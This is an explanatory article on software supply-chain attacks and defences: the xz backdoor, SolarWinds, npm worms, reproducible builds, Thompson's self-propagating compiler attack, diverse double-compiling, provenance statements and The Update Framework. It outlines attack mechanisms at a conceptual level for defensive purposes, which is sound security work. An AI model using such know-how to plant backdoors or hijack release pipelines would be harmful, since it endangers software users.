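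Lins and colleagues also suggest that a second authorised person approve every change. At xz that person would have been Collin. He would have seen two unreadable test files of a kind the project had always accepted. No rule about repository changes would have shown him the trigger, which was not in the repository. Storing the commands that generate test files, instead of the files themselves, would have helped more, because a reviewer can read commands.

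Another option is to verify people's identities. Debian's packagers meet in person and inspect identity documents before they vouch for each other's keys, and Lins and colleagues suggest a similar check, perhaps with government-issued digital identities, for anyone promoted to maintainer. They concede that attackers can steal an identity or pay its owner to lend it. Paying maintainers might have made Collin less dependent on a stranger's help, but LWN doubts that this would be enough, because well-paid maintainers welcome help too.

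In their study of GitHub events, Przymus and Durieux point in hindsight to an unusual amount of time spent on the project, rapid changes in apparent expertise, and a steady takeover of Collin's duties. They acknowledge that an enthusiastic volunteer would look much the same. They also studied only one case and knew how it ended, so nobody can tell from their data how many honest contributors would show the same signs.

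Comparing the compiled library with an older one is more promising. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) gave language models the functions that differed most between versions 5.4.7 and 5.6.0 and asked whether the change was malicious. GPT-5 classified it as malicious, but the smaller GPT-5 mini classified it as harmless when working from its own summaries. This was a single case, tested about a year and a half after public analyses of the backdoor, which the models may have seen in training.

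Hamer and colleagues identified 35 techniques in the xz attack and 29 recommended security practices that counter at least one of them. SLSA, the framework discussed earlier, contains 7 per cent of those practices, and ten frameworks together contain 90 per cent. SLSA's low score partly reflects its narrow scope, since it includes only six of the 73 practices in the study. The 90 per cent figure offers little reassurance, because a practice counts if it counters a single technique, even if it would not have stopped the attack. None of the ten frameworks includes a practice of companies helping to sustain the open-source projects they depend on.

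If distributions had all built from the repository, Tan could have tried putting the trigger there in readable form. A smaller piece of sabotage suggests that this might have worked. On 28 February 2024, a change to the build instructions added a stray full stop to a short program that tested whether the machine supported Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can access. The full stop prevented the test from compiling, so the build always treated Landlock as missing and left the protection out. The change was in the public repository, where Collin is recorded as having committed it. Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the full stop.

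## Reviewing code changes and release archives

Jia Tan could publish an xz release alone, and no rule required anyone to compare the archive with the repository. To close those gaps, a project has to control who may change the source and then check what they changed. Five measures cover most of this work, listed here in roughly the order they apply to a change before release.

1. Limit publishing rights. Only the few people who make releases should be able to publish one. Many projects also let an automatic script publish new versions, so the script needs the same protection as a person's account.
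2. Require a second reviewer. The hosting service can hold every change until someone other than its author approves it. The rule has to bind maintainers too, because a hostile or hacked maintainer is the main reason for having it.
3. Review build scripts and binary test files as code. A build script can add a file to the product while the program's own source stays untouched. If nobody can read a test file, the reviewer should ask for the commands that generate it.
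4. Compare the release archive with the repository before users install it.
5. Build in separate phases, and let each phase use only the files it needs, so that test data cannot end up in the product.

### Comparing an archive with its repository

Release archives normally contain extra files, so a list of differences is not enough. The checker has to make a second archive by running the project's own packaging command on the source as it stood when the project marked the release, then compare the hashes of the files in the two archives. Most should match. Some generated files will differ only because the maintainer had another version of the generating tool, which the checker can test by installing the same version. The checker must compare any file copied from another project with that project's original, which is how Collin Funk found the malicious lines in xz's build-to-host.m4.

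Lasse Collin made such a comparison for one harmless release because Tan's archive had looked odd. The check would work better if each distribution did it routinely, since the person who made the archive should not be the one to vouch for it. A match shows that the archive came from the public source, so the check cannot catch malicious code already in the repository.

### Keeping test files out of the product

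The xz backdoor got into the library because the build read files that only the tests should have needed. To prevent this kind of access, Pappas and Gazzillo (2026), in *Build Code is Still Code*, propose dividing a build into phases, such as configuring, compiling and testing, and giving each phase its own permissions. They argue that developers check build scripts much less rigorously than program code, even though the scripts can be very long. The Linux kernel has more than 200,000 lines of them.

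Pappas and Gazzillo's prototype, Foreman, is only 177 lines long. The user lists the command that runs each phase of the build and the folders that the phase must not touch. Foreman records each file's last access time before running the phase, checks the times again afterwards, and prints a warning if the phase has accessed a forbidden file. For the backdoored version of xz, Pappas and Gazzillo wrote a single restriction, which barred the compile phase from the folder of test files. Foreman gave two warnings, naming the two files in which Tan had hidden the script and the backdoor.

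That is one case, and the researchers already knew what the rule had to catch. Still, a careful packager could have written the same rule in 2023, since a compiler has no obvious need for test files. The configure phase is harder to restrict because in xz it does use the test files, and blocking access to them would have produced dozens of false alarms. An attacker who did all the unpacking during configuration might therefore get past this rule.

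Pappas and Gazzillo also list SolarWinds among the attacks that phase separation ought to catch. The current version of Foreman would not catch it, because Foreman records which files a phase used but not whether the phase read or changed them, and every compiler has to read the source. Someone also has to write the rules, and at xz that could have been Tan. Distributions could write them instead. They could also run each phase in a sealed environment that blocks forbidden files, which is Pappas and Gazzillo's next aim.

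### Testing for behaviour that a change adds

Another approach is to run the old and new versions side by side and look for behaviour that only the new one has. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents a tool for this called Lily. Like OSS-Fuzz, Lily uses fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically varied inputs. During these runs, it records the program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program.

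Lily raises an alarm over an input only if the new version responds with a combination of system calls that it never produces on ordinary inputs saved from earlier runs, and the old version does not produce that combination on the same input. The first condition allows for legitimate new features, and the second for odd behaviour the old version already had.

In 2011 attackers replaced the official release of the file-transfer server vsFTPd with one that gave full control of the machine to anyone whose username contained ":)". The infected release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines in five files. Fuzzing eventually produced a username containing those characters, and Lily's report narrowed the suspicious code to seven lines in one file. Those lines opened a network connection and started a command shell. The researchers found no public change history for vsFTPd, so nobody could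 have compared this archive with a repository.

The researchers tested Lily on 13 open-source programs. They collected 432 ordinary changes and 50 ordinary releases, and made 13 changes and 50 releases that contained a backdoor. Three of the backdoors came from real attacks, and the other ten were synthetic, from a benchmark the same group had published earlier. Each trial lasted ten minutes, a common limit for automatic tests of new changes, and they ran every trial 20 times.

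| Trials that raised an alarm | Single changes | Whole releases |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, full Lily | 233 of 260 (90%) | 828 of 1,000 (83%) |
| Harmless, full Lily | 17 of 8,640 (0.2%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |
| Harmless, first condition only | 1,168 of 8,640 (14%) | 199 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Harmless, second condition only | 902 of 8,640 (10%) | 581 of 1,000 (58%) |

Lily detected each backdoor in at least one of 20 trials. It flagged two releases of one audio library in every trial, which accounted for 40 of its 43 false alarms on releases.

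Backdoors are so rare that most alarms would still be false. If one release in 10,000 contained a backdoor, about one alarm in 500 would be genuine at the rates in the table. Distributions could probably tolerate this many false alarms because the reports averaged 12 lines or fewer per program, even when two releases differed by millions of lines.

The larger weakness is that fuzzing reaches only part of a program. Across 337 code changes, it covered about 32 per cent of the relevant lines on average, mainly because many projects have poor fuzzing set-ups. For old releases of the image library libpng, Lily detected the backdoor in only 39 per cent of trials.

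xz was not one of the test cases, and Lily would probably have missed its backdoor. Random inputs will not produce the attacker's signature, and without it the backdoor let each login proceed normally. Kokkonis and colleagues accept that a cryptographic check can defeat fuzzing. They reply that projects already receive reports on which lines fuzzing never reached, so new unreachable code could attract attention. This doesn't help much with xz, whose backdoor arrived already compiled and had no source lines to appear in a report.

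A hostile maintainer could also interfere with Lily. In many projects the core maintainers can skip automatic tests by putting a command in the message that accompanies a change, so the researchers suggest that the hosting platform run Lily outside the project's control. An attacker might instead plant inputs among the ordinary ones, so that the backdoor's trigger already looks normal. With 100 planted inputs, detection fell to 54 per cent for single changes and 46 per cent for releases. A stricter mode restored detection but raised false alarms to about 2.5 and 18 per cent respectively.

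### Takeover attempts after xz

In April 2024, soon after the xz discovery, the heads of two foundations that support open-source software warned that other projects might be targets. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam's *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* described a series of similar emails, under different names, to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects. The emails pressed OpenJS to update one of its projects to fix "critical vulnerabilities", without naming any, and asked it to make the sender a maintainer despite little earlier involvement. OpenJS gave nobody access. Its staff noticed a similar pattern at two JavaScript projects hosted elsewhere, and warned the leaders of those projects and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

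In these cases, controlling who gets rights was enough, and no reviewer had to find malicious code. But the senders were much clumsier than Tan, who did months of useful work first. The alert doesn't identify the senders, so it is only weak evidence of an organised campaign.

Its list of warning signs is still useful. Two of the signs, unknown accounts vouching for a newcomer and false urgency that pushes a maintainer to skip a check, fit the emails that Collin received in 2022. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam recommend having a second reviewer even for a maintainer's own changes, giving publishing rights to few people, and regularly checking who holds those rights and whether anyone has met them. They concede that such practices "will not thwart a persistent social engineering attack".

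### Shai-Hulud, a worm that publishes updates

An attacker with stolen credentials doesn't need to win anyone's trust. Shai-Hulud is a worm, or self-copying program, that spreads through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On a developer's machine, it searches for passwords and access tokens and sends them to the attackers. It then logs in to npm as that developer and publishes new versions of their other packages with its code added. When other developers install those versions, the worm runs on their machines and does the same.

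The first wave, in September 2025, compromised more than 500 packages, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). In November a second wave spread through hijacked maintainer accounts and ran its code during installation, according to *NPM Supply Chain Compromise Activity* (2025), a Western Australian government advisory from WASOC. On 19 May 2026 attackers published 639 infected versions of 323 packages within an hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*. The group behind the worm released its source code the same month. In August attackers took over one maintainer's GitHub account, and the infection reached 444 packages with more than two billion combined monthly downloads. IT Pro's *‘Shai-Hulud: Here We Go Again’* reports that this variant used a stolen token to list every package the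 victim could publish, then downloaded and unpacked the current archive of each.

The August worm added code to published archives, and Antipov (2026), in *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm* ("The Shai-Hulud worm has reached npm"), noted that it left no trace in the repository. A second reviewer would therefore have had no change to review, but comparing each archive with its repository should have exposed the added code.

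A similar worm in February 2026 could also edit the victim's project files to include a malicious package and push the change to the repository from the victim's own account, according to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026). An archive built from that repository would match it, so comparing the two would not reveal the change, and the second reviewer becomes the important check. The victim's login is not enough to get the change accepted if a colleague must also approve it and asks why the project suddenly needs an unknown package.

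In May 2026, attackers compromised TanStack, a set of JavaScript tools, by a different route. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) explains that they exploited weaknesses in the project's automatic workflows, extracted an access token while one was running, and published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. The packages had valid provenance statements, which are signed records of the source and build service that produced a file, because the project's real release system had produced them (Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* attributes this finding to the security company StepSecurity). Removing people's publishing rights would not have helped, because the workflow had its own.

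npm now offers a way to put a person back into this step. Under the system in GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), a script uploads a new version to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. Projects can restrict their scripts to the queue. An attacker with a script's token could then submit 84 versions, but a maintainer would see 84 releases that nobody had planned. The protection is weaker if the malicious code is inside a release that the maintainer expects, because many people will approve it without opening the archive.

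The feature is also optional. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026) quotes a security researcher who urged every npm publisher to turn it on immediately, and a Reddit commenter who called it "a reduction in spread rate". That description seems about right, but slowing a worm that infects hundreds of packages in an hour is still very useful.

Automatic scanning can miss even known malware. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reported in September that npm's scanning had missed a known Shai-Hulud payload in four package releases. Outside researchers can be quick, however. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) describes how, on 8 October 2026, they spotted a malicious version of a package from Tensorlake, a company whose platform runs AI agents, about 11 minutes after it appeared. The package averages 12,000 downloads a week, or about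 13 every 11 minutes. A user who waited even a day before installing new versions would have avoided the malicious version, and pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, now imposes a delay by default.

### One volunteer, two personas

Many projects have one unpaid maintainer, so a rule that a second person must approve every change would stop them altogether. Even larger projects may get little real review. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among 12 participants from six US government agencies. One participant said that, whatever the theory about many eyes finding every bug, nobody is really reviewing the code.

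The second reviewer could come from outside the project, though. Distributions already handle each new version before their users get it, so one person at Debian who checked an archive or read a 12-line report from Lily would protect everyone who runs Debian. Companies and governments can also pay for reviewers' time. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam say that funds such as Alpha-Omega, which Microsoft, Google and Amazon support, and Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund have improved security at Node.js and jQuery. OpenJS receives some of this money, so their assessment is not independent, but it is plausible.

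An outside reviewer also reduces the risk that the second reviewer is the attacker under another name. Whoever ran the probably fake accounts that pressured Collin could just as easily have run another that approved Tan's changes. A project that knows the contributor and the reviewer only by email cannot rule this out. An attacker has much less influence over which employee of a distribution examines the release.

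Identity checks would address fake accounts more directly. Some participants at the summit said that organisations already check the identities of all the open-source maintainers whose work they use, and that fake accounts are easy to create otherwise. Others objected that this goes against the nature of open source, where a contributor may be anonymous but has a public record of work. Some people need anonymity because their government or employer would punish them for contributing. A reasonable compromise is to let anyone propose changes under any name and require identification only from those who can publish releases, with a foundation keeping the names confidential. That would still exclude some good maintainers, and an intelligence agency could get past the check by giving its officers convincing false papers.

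Judging contributors by their record isn't reliable either. Kokkonis and colleagues report that a model other researchers trained to spot unusual contributor behaviour caught 15 of 19 attacks but averaged about 11 per cent false alarms. For a project with little time, archive comparison and phase separation seem like better choices, because they work the same way whoever wrote the code.

These measures do nothing about a malicious change that looks like an honest mistake. One summit participant thought the most effective malicious change would copy an example from the public catalogue of common programming weaknesses, because its author could always claim it was a mistake. The stray full stop that disabled Landlock in xz could also pass for a mistake.

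## Rebuilding the software independently

The SolarWinds backdoor was never in the repository, so anyone who built the same source on a clean machine would have got a file without it and could have compared that file with the published one.

The comparison only works if two honest builds produce the same file, and usually they don't. A project first has to make its build reproducible, meaning that anyone who repeats it from the same source and instructions gets bit-for-bit the same output.

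### Making two builds match

The output of a build depends on more than the source code:

$$F = B(S, T, E)$$

Here $F$ is the finished file, $B$ the build instructions and $S$ the source code. $T$ is the tools, such as the compiler, which turns source code into instructions the processor can run. $E$ is the environment, which is everything else the build can read, including the clock, the name of the folder it runs in, the language settings and the order in which the disk lists its files. Two people can be sure of getting the same $F$ only if every input that affects it is the same for both.

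1. Fix the source. The project identifies it by a hash. A label such as "version 1.5.2" is too weak, because someone can later move the label to different code.
2. Fix the tools. A lock file lists the exact version of every tool and library, since a newer compiler may turn the same source into different, equally correct instructions.
3. Neutralise the environment. Many tools write the current time into their output, so the project substitutes a fixed date. It also sorts lists of files before packing them and keeps folder names out of the result.
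4. Rebuild on an unrelated machine, ideally one with a different owner.
5. Compare the hashes, and treat any mismatch as an alarm until someone has explained it.

A mismatch does not show whether either file is bad, or which one. Programs such as diffoscope unpack both files and list where they differ, which helps an engineer start looking for the cause. A match shows only that the declared inputs produce the file. If $S$ contains a malicious line, or $T$ a malicious compiler, both copies will contain the resulting malicious code.

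### How often rebuilds match

PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, does badly on this test. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich, White and colleagues, 2026) used two automatic tools, Oracle's macaron and Google's oss-rebuild, to try to rebuild up to five recent releases from each of about 2,400 popular packages. (Two of the paper's four authors work for Oracle, which also supported the study.) PyPI's records rarely include every input to a build, so the tools had to infer each release's source and build commands before trying to build its wheel, the ready-to-install file that most users download.

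| Releases (share of the 10,449 attempted) | macaron | oss-rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Tool produced a wheel | 7,106 (68%) | 5,908 (57%) |
| Wheel identical to the published one | 1,092 (10%) | 1,131 (11%) |
| Wheel equivalent to the published one | 3,588 (34%) | 4,374 (42%) |

Dietrich and colleagues give higher figures for identical wheels, 15.4 and 19.1 per cent, because they count only successful rebuilds. Even the lower figures in the table would fall if the sample included the 1,731 releases that contain compiled parts, which neither tool attempts to rebuild. Rebuilding would be most valuable for those releases, because few users can check compiled code by eye, whereas the other wheels mostly contain readable Python.

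Mismatches usually had a trivial cause that left the program itself unchanged. Each wheel contains a small file that records which tool built it, such as "setuptools (75.6.0)", and a rebuild with another version changes that line. A second file lists the hashes of all the others, so it changes too, and so does the hash of the whole wheel.

Whether or not these differences are trivial, they make a mismatch almost useless as a warning of tampering. More than four in five comparisons ended in a mismatch, so a tampered wheel would be one among thousands of harmless ones. Dietrich and colleagues warn that engineers who receive mostly pointless alerts learn to ignore them.

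Their tool, daleq4py, makes a looser comparison. It ignores differences that cannot affect what a package does, such as comments, line endings and the names of well-known build tools, and checks whether the rest is identical. The last row of the table shows how many wheels passed, counting only those whose source the researchers had matched to the published release. Another 2,372 rebuilds from macaron and 1,167 from oss-rebuild had matching source but failed. The differences in most of these are probably harmless too, because the rules don't yet cover all such differences.

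A looser comparison lets an attacker hide changes in whatever the tool discards. Dietrich and colleagues consider their rules safe based on careful reading, without a machine-checked proof. This weaker assurance seems acceptable in exchange for alarms that people might act on, particularly since the rules are public and others can check them.

NixOS, a Linux distribution, does much better. Dietrich and colleagues report that Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt more than 700,000 packages from its collection in 2025 and found high but not perfect reproducibility. Build dates left in the output caused a significant share of the failures. The two results are not directly comparable, because a NixOS recipe declares every input and the build runs in a sealed environment that excludes undeclared ones, so a rebuilder does not have to guess the inputs. On PyPI, macaron could not identify the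 source repository in 42 per cent of its failures.

Rebuilding the software takes little computing power. The whole PyPI experiment ran on one 12-core Apple computer in about 24 days. Most of the work is persuading thousands of projects to record their inputs, and anyone who wants to repeat the training of a neural network faces the same work.

### A compiler that infects its successor

Two rebuilders on unrelated machines may still use the same compiler. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson showed why that is a risk.

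Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, and use the existing version to turn the next version's source code into a working program. An attacker can exploit this loop in three steps.

1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source: when compiling the login program, insert a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can see this rule.
2. The attacker adds another rule: when compiling the compiler itself, insert both rules.
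3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting compiler, and deletes both rules from the source.

The compiler's source is now clean. But when the installed compiler compiles that source, it puts both rules into the new compiler, which will do the same to its successor. The login program's source is also clean, but every compiled copy has the secret password. Reading all the source code would not reveal the attack, and two rebuilders using this compiler would get matching hashes.

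Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that Thompson built a prototype. They also point out that his method requires the compiler to recognise its own source, so a large enough rewrite could stop the backdoor from spreading, although nobody would learn that it had been there.

### Diverse double-compiling

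David Wheeler proposed a test for such a compiler in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. The test needs a second compiler of independent origin. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its published source, and $C$ the second compiler, and let $A(s)$ be the program that $A$ produces from $s$.

1. Compile $s$ with $A$. The result, $A(s)$, should be identical to $A$ if the developers made $A$ in the usual way, by having the compiler compile itself.
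2. Compile $s$ with $C$ to get a new compiler, $X = C(s)$. Its bits will differ from those of $A$, because $C$ chooses different processor instructions. It should still do the same job, since it comes from the same source.
3. Compile $s$ again, this time with $X$, to get $Y = X(s)$.
4. Compare $Y$ with $A(s)$.

If $A$ is honest, $A$ and $X$ are two versions of one program that differ only in their internal instructions. They must produce the same output from the same input, so $Y$ and $A(s)$ are identical. If $A$ carries Thompson's rules, it inserts them into $A(s)$. But $X$ was built from clean source with $C$ and does not have them, so $Y$ is clean and does not match $A(s)$.

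The second compilation is essential because two different compilers will almost never produce the same bits, so comparing $A$ directly with $X$ would be pointless. The compiler's build also has to be reproducible, or $Y$ and $A(s)$ will differ for harmless reasons.

$C$ can be slow, and can even have a backdoor of its own, as long as it does not recognise $s$ and plant the same rules. To evade this check, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, without knowing which second compiler a future checker will choose. Wheeler's demonstrations included GCC, a widely used free compiler, and a compiler he had corrupted on purpose.

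### One altered tool and a whole Linux distribution

Diverse double-compiling replaces the compiler but leaves every other build tool in place. In October 2026 Malka and colleagues showed that one of those tools can carry Thompson's attack through an entire distribution.

Nobody can build a distribution from source code alone, because the first build needs a working compiler and some basic utilities. These ready-made programs are called the bootstrap seed, and NixOS has about twenty of them. The researchers altered one, strip, which removes unneeded information from finished programs. Strip never reads source code, but by default NixOS runs it on the programs in every package it builds, including each new copy of strip.

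This creates the same loop as Thompson's compiler. The altered strip adds hidden code to the programs it processes, including the new strip that NixOS builds from clean source. NixOS rebuilds its basic tools in several stages so that the final set no longer refers to the seed, but the hidden code survived every stage. Rewriting strip's source would not remove it, because the attack doesn't depend on the source.

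The researchers then built the NixOS graphical installer, which contains 3,799 programs that a user can start. In this experiment the hidden code only printed a message. Of the 3,791 programs that can start from a command line, all printed it except Firefox, whose recipe skips strip. Every package built successfully, and the installer passed all of its normal tests.

An attacker would have to change one file in the seed, either by breaking into the system that publishes it or by persuading the maintainers to accept a new seed. Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining that kind of influence over xz. The prototype works only on NixOS, and other distributions may not run strip by default. Malka and colleagues found that another NixOS tool, patchelf, meets the same conditions, and they think ordinary file-copying commands could plausibly be used the same way.

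Reproducible builds would not expose this attack if every rebuilder started from the same seed, because every rebuild would contain the same hidden code. Rebuilding from an unrelated seed should expose it, which would extend Wheeler's idea from the compiler to the whole set of tools. This would work only if a clean build produced the same files from either seed.

### Starting from a few hundred bytes

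Another defence is to make the seed small enough to inspect. GNU Guix, a distribution built on similar principles to NixOS, has reduced its seed to a few hundred bytes, which one person could check byte by byte. The seed helps build a slightly more capable tool from readable source, that tool builds the next one, and so on up to a full compiler. The Camlboot project does something similar for the programming language OCaml, and also compares its result with one from a different compiler.

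Somebody still has to read the source code for every program in the chain. The seed doesn't include the operating system and processor that run the first steps, so a checker has to trust them or repeat the work on different ones. The remaining risk is much smaller than in the usual arrangement, where the seed includes a complete compiler that nobody can realistically read.

### Provenance statements

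Rebuilding takes effort, so software registries increasingly offer an easier alternative, the provenance statement, which the build service creates automatically. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, a provenance statement under the SLSA framework records the source, the build service, the build instructions and their settings, and the hashes of other packages the build used.

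PyPI now displays this information in a security tab on each project's page. Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026) reports that PyPI warns users when a release comes from a different repository or workflow than the previous one, or when a project stops supplying statements it used to supply. A thief who uploads a package from a private computer with a stolen password would probably trigger a warning if the project normally provides statements. Many older releases have no statements, so a missing statement is not suspicious by itself.

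Making a provenance statement doesn't involve repeating the build. If an intruder swapped a file inside the build service, as intruders did at SolarWinds with the SUNSPOT malware, the statement would still name the correct source and service, but the built software would contain the intruder's code.

Statements can also mislead when everyone is honest. For version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a Python testing tool, the statement named the change that had started the release process, but a later change had updated the version number, so macaron built version 1.5.1 when it followed the statement.

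In 2026 attackers repeatedly published malicious packages with valid statements. StepSecurity called the worm that infected TanStack's packages in May the first documented npm worm to do this. The worm's statements met SLSA's Build Level 3, which is meant for build services that resist tampering. In July an attacker stole an access token from AsyncAPI, a project for describing messaging systems, and inserted malicious code into one source file per package. The project's own release process then published the packages with valid statements, according to Microsoft (2026).

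The clearest example came in September. CloudSEK, a security company, found that someone had used the account of the maintainer of dforge-mcp, an npm package. The attacker changed three lines so that any new change to the main branch would start a release, and 14 minutes later altered the release process to publish without a person's approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*. The malicious version was the latest on npm for about 36 minutes and had a valid provenance statement that named the attacker's change as the source. CloudSEK noted that provenance confirms where a package was built but doesn't show whether its source can be trusted.

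Rebuilding would probably not have exposed the malicious code in dforge-mcp or the AsyncAPI packages, because the code was in the declared source and every rebuild would have included it. Requiring a second person to approve each change could have stopped the dforge-mcp attack, which depended on pushing changes directly to the main branch. CloudSEK also recommends an alert whenever someone edits the rules that start a release.

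On 9 November 2026 attackers published a malicious version of bee-js, a JavaScript library for the Swarm storage network, through the project's own release automation. It was the latest version on npm for about 75 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026). Its code ran during installation and was designed to steal the key to a user's cryptocurrency wallet and install a backdoor. Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026) attributes the break-in to compromised maintainer accounts, but one of the project's maintainers wrote that the attacker of its companion program, Swarm Desktop, had used stolen credentials for the automated build system. Either way, a provenance statement from the release automation would have identified the right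 project and build system.

Very few people seem to have installed the bee-js release. One security company roughly estimated ten downloads, including those by scanners. The maintainers replaced the Swarm Desktop release the same day with the previous version's code, signed with a new certificate.

Provenance and rebuilding work better together. A provenance statement gives the rebuilder the exact source and instructions, which the PyPI tools often had to guess, and a rebuild tests whether the statement is true. macaron already uses PyPI's statements in this way. After an attack, the statement also shows investigators where to look, as it did for dforge-mcp.

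### Orion and xz rebuilt

Rebuilding Orion on a clean machine and comparing the result with the released file would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, because SUNSPOT inserted it only on the infected build server. The comparison could also have kept the investigation of the Justice Department's 2020 report from failing, since it would have led the engineers to the code that was missing from their source.

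An independent rebuild of Orion would have exposed the malicious update only if three conditions had already been met. Orion's build had to be reproducible, or the mismatch would have looked like the harmless ones on PyPI. The rebuild machine had to be out of reach of intruders who had spent more than a year inside SolarWinds' network. The rebuilder also needed Orion's private source code, so customers could not have done it themselves. An outside auditor could have met the last two conditions by using a separate machine and getting the source under a confidentiality agreement. Customers would then have had to trust the auditor and SolarWinds not to make the same mistake or collude.

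Rebuilding xz 5.6.0 from its release archive in an exact copy of the distribution's build environment would have reproduced the backdoor, because the copy would have met the conditions that the trigger checked for. The rebuilt library would then have matched the distributed one, making the backdoor harder to notice. Someone who compiled the archive by hand, without copying that environment, would have got a clean library that didn't match. They would most likely have blamed their own careless set-up, since so many harmless mismatches have that cause.

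Building the library once from the archive and once from the public repository would have been a better test. With a reproducible build, the two libraries would have differed unless Tan had also put the trigger in the repository.

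## Requiring several signatures for an update

An outsider who rebuilds a program and finds a mismatch can warn people, but updaters will keep installing the file because its signature is still valid. The outsider would have more power if updaters also required their signature. A threshold rule can do this by making an update valid only if at least $k$ of $n$ named key holders have signed it. The rule also protects users if a thief steals one of the keys.

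### One upload key and 2,950 servers

cPGuard is a security program for Linux web-hosting servers, made by a company called OPSSHIELD. On 2 November 2026 an attacker uploaded eight fake versions to the storage from which customers' servers fetch their updates. The uploads took five minutes. During the next 70 minutes or so, about 2,950 servers installed a fake update and ran it with full control of the machine, according to Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*. It collected password hashes, login keys and command histories, and left a hidden way back in.

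The attacker had needed only about ten hours, and began by ordering a free trial under a false name to study how the program contacts OPSSHIELD. The exposure may have lasted longer than 70 minutes. OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) puts detection "within 12 hours", and its sample log shows a server installing five of the fake versions over ten hours, though the log may be an illustration.

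The attacker used a key that gave access to the update storage, and OPSSHIELD did not know how they had obtained it. Help Net Security's account mentions no signature check on the customers' servers. Either the attacker found a way to pass one, or there was none and anyone who could upload a file could run it on every customer's server.

In a similar case in January 2026, intruders got into a regional update server for eScan, an antivirus program from the Indian company MicroWorld, and distributed a malicious file for about two hours. The Hacker News' *eScan Antivirus Update Servers Compromised to Deliver Multi-Stage Malware* (2026) reports that the file's signature was invalid, yet it evidently ran on customers' machines. The file also blocked further updates, so customers had to contact the company for the fix. Requiring more signatures would not have helped if the updater ran files without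 a valid one.

### Four roles with different keys

The Update Framework (TUF) is a public specification for update systems. It grew out of the updater for Tor, the anonymity software, and its designers assumed that some keys would eventually be stolen. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) argue that keys a machine uses every day have to sit on a server, where they are easiest to steal, so those keys should be able to do the least damage.

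TUF therefore divides the work among four roles. Each has its own keys, its own threshold and one kind of signed file.

- The root role signs a list of the keys that belong to all four roles, with the threshold for each. Every copy of the updater comes with this list. The root keys stay offline, for example in a device locked in a safe, and their holders rarely use them.
- The targets role signs a list of the files that users may install, with the hash and size of each. Its keys also belong offline, but their holders need them for every release.
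- The snapshot role signs a list of the current version numbers of all the targets lists, since a large project can have thousands.
- The timestamp role signs a short note that identifies the current snapshot list. A machine signs a fresh note every day or so, which means that this key has to be online.

Every signed file has an expiry date. The principle in The Update Framework's *Security* is that trust should lapse unless someone renews it.

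### What the updater checks

Suppose a laptop holds version 6 of the root list and looks for updates on a Monday morning.

1. It asks for version 7 of the root list. If there is one, the new list must carry enough signatures under the rules of version 6 and also under its own rules. The laptop repeats this for version 8 and so on until it has the latest list. It now knows which keys the project has withdrawn, so a thief can no longer use them.
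2. It downloads the timestamp note and rejects it if the version number is lower than the last one it saw. This stops a rollback attack, in which someone offers old software with known holes. It also rejects a note that has expired, which limits a freeze attack, in which someone keeps sending last month's genuine files so that the user never hears about a fix.
3. It downloads the snapshot list and compares it with the timestamp note. No targets list may have gone back to a lower version or disappeared since the last check.
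4. It downloads the targets list, which must be the version that the snapshot names. These comparisons stop a mix-and-match attack, which combines files that were never on the server together, such as this week's program and last year's version of a library it uses. The list must also carry enough signatures from the targets keys, so one stolen key is not enough if the threshold is two or more.
5. It downloads the update itself, stops if the file is longer than the list allows, and compares the hash. The size limit defeats a server that sends data endlessly to fill the disk. Only then does the installer get the file.

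The laptop checks the signatures and the expiry date on all four lists. An attacker who controls its internet connection can still block the update, but the laptop can detect that something is wrong if its clock is right.

A thief with the online keys could also cause trouble that outlasts the theft by publishing lists with very high version numbers, because the updater would then treat every later genuine list as a rollback. TUF calls this a fast-forward attack. When the root list replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys, the updater deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, which resets the version count.

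### Delegation on a large registry

A registry such as PyPI publishes new packages too often for anyone to fetch keys from a safe each time. TUF therefore lets the targets role delegate signing to developers. The role signs a statement that a certain developer's key is valid for a certain package, and the developer then signs that package's releases. The updater checks that every role in the chain has authority over the file, so a thief with one developer's key cannot publish anyone else's package.

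Samuel and colleagues built a prototype of this for PyPI, which had just over 8,000 libraries at the time, and gave each library its own delegated role. The snapshot list grew to about 1.5 megabytes and changed whenever any developer released anything. Compression cut it to 460 kilobytes, about as much as the existing installer downloaded on each run without any security.

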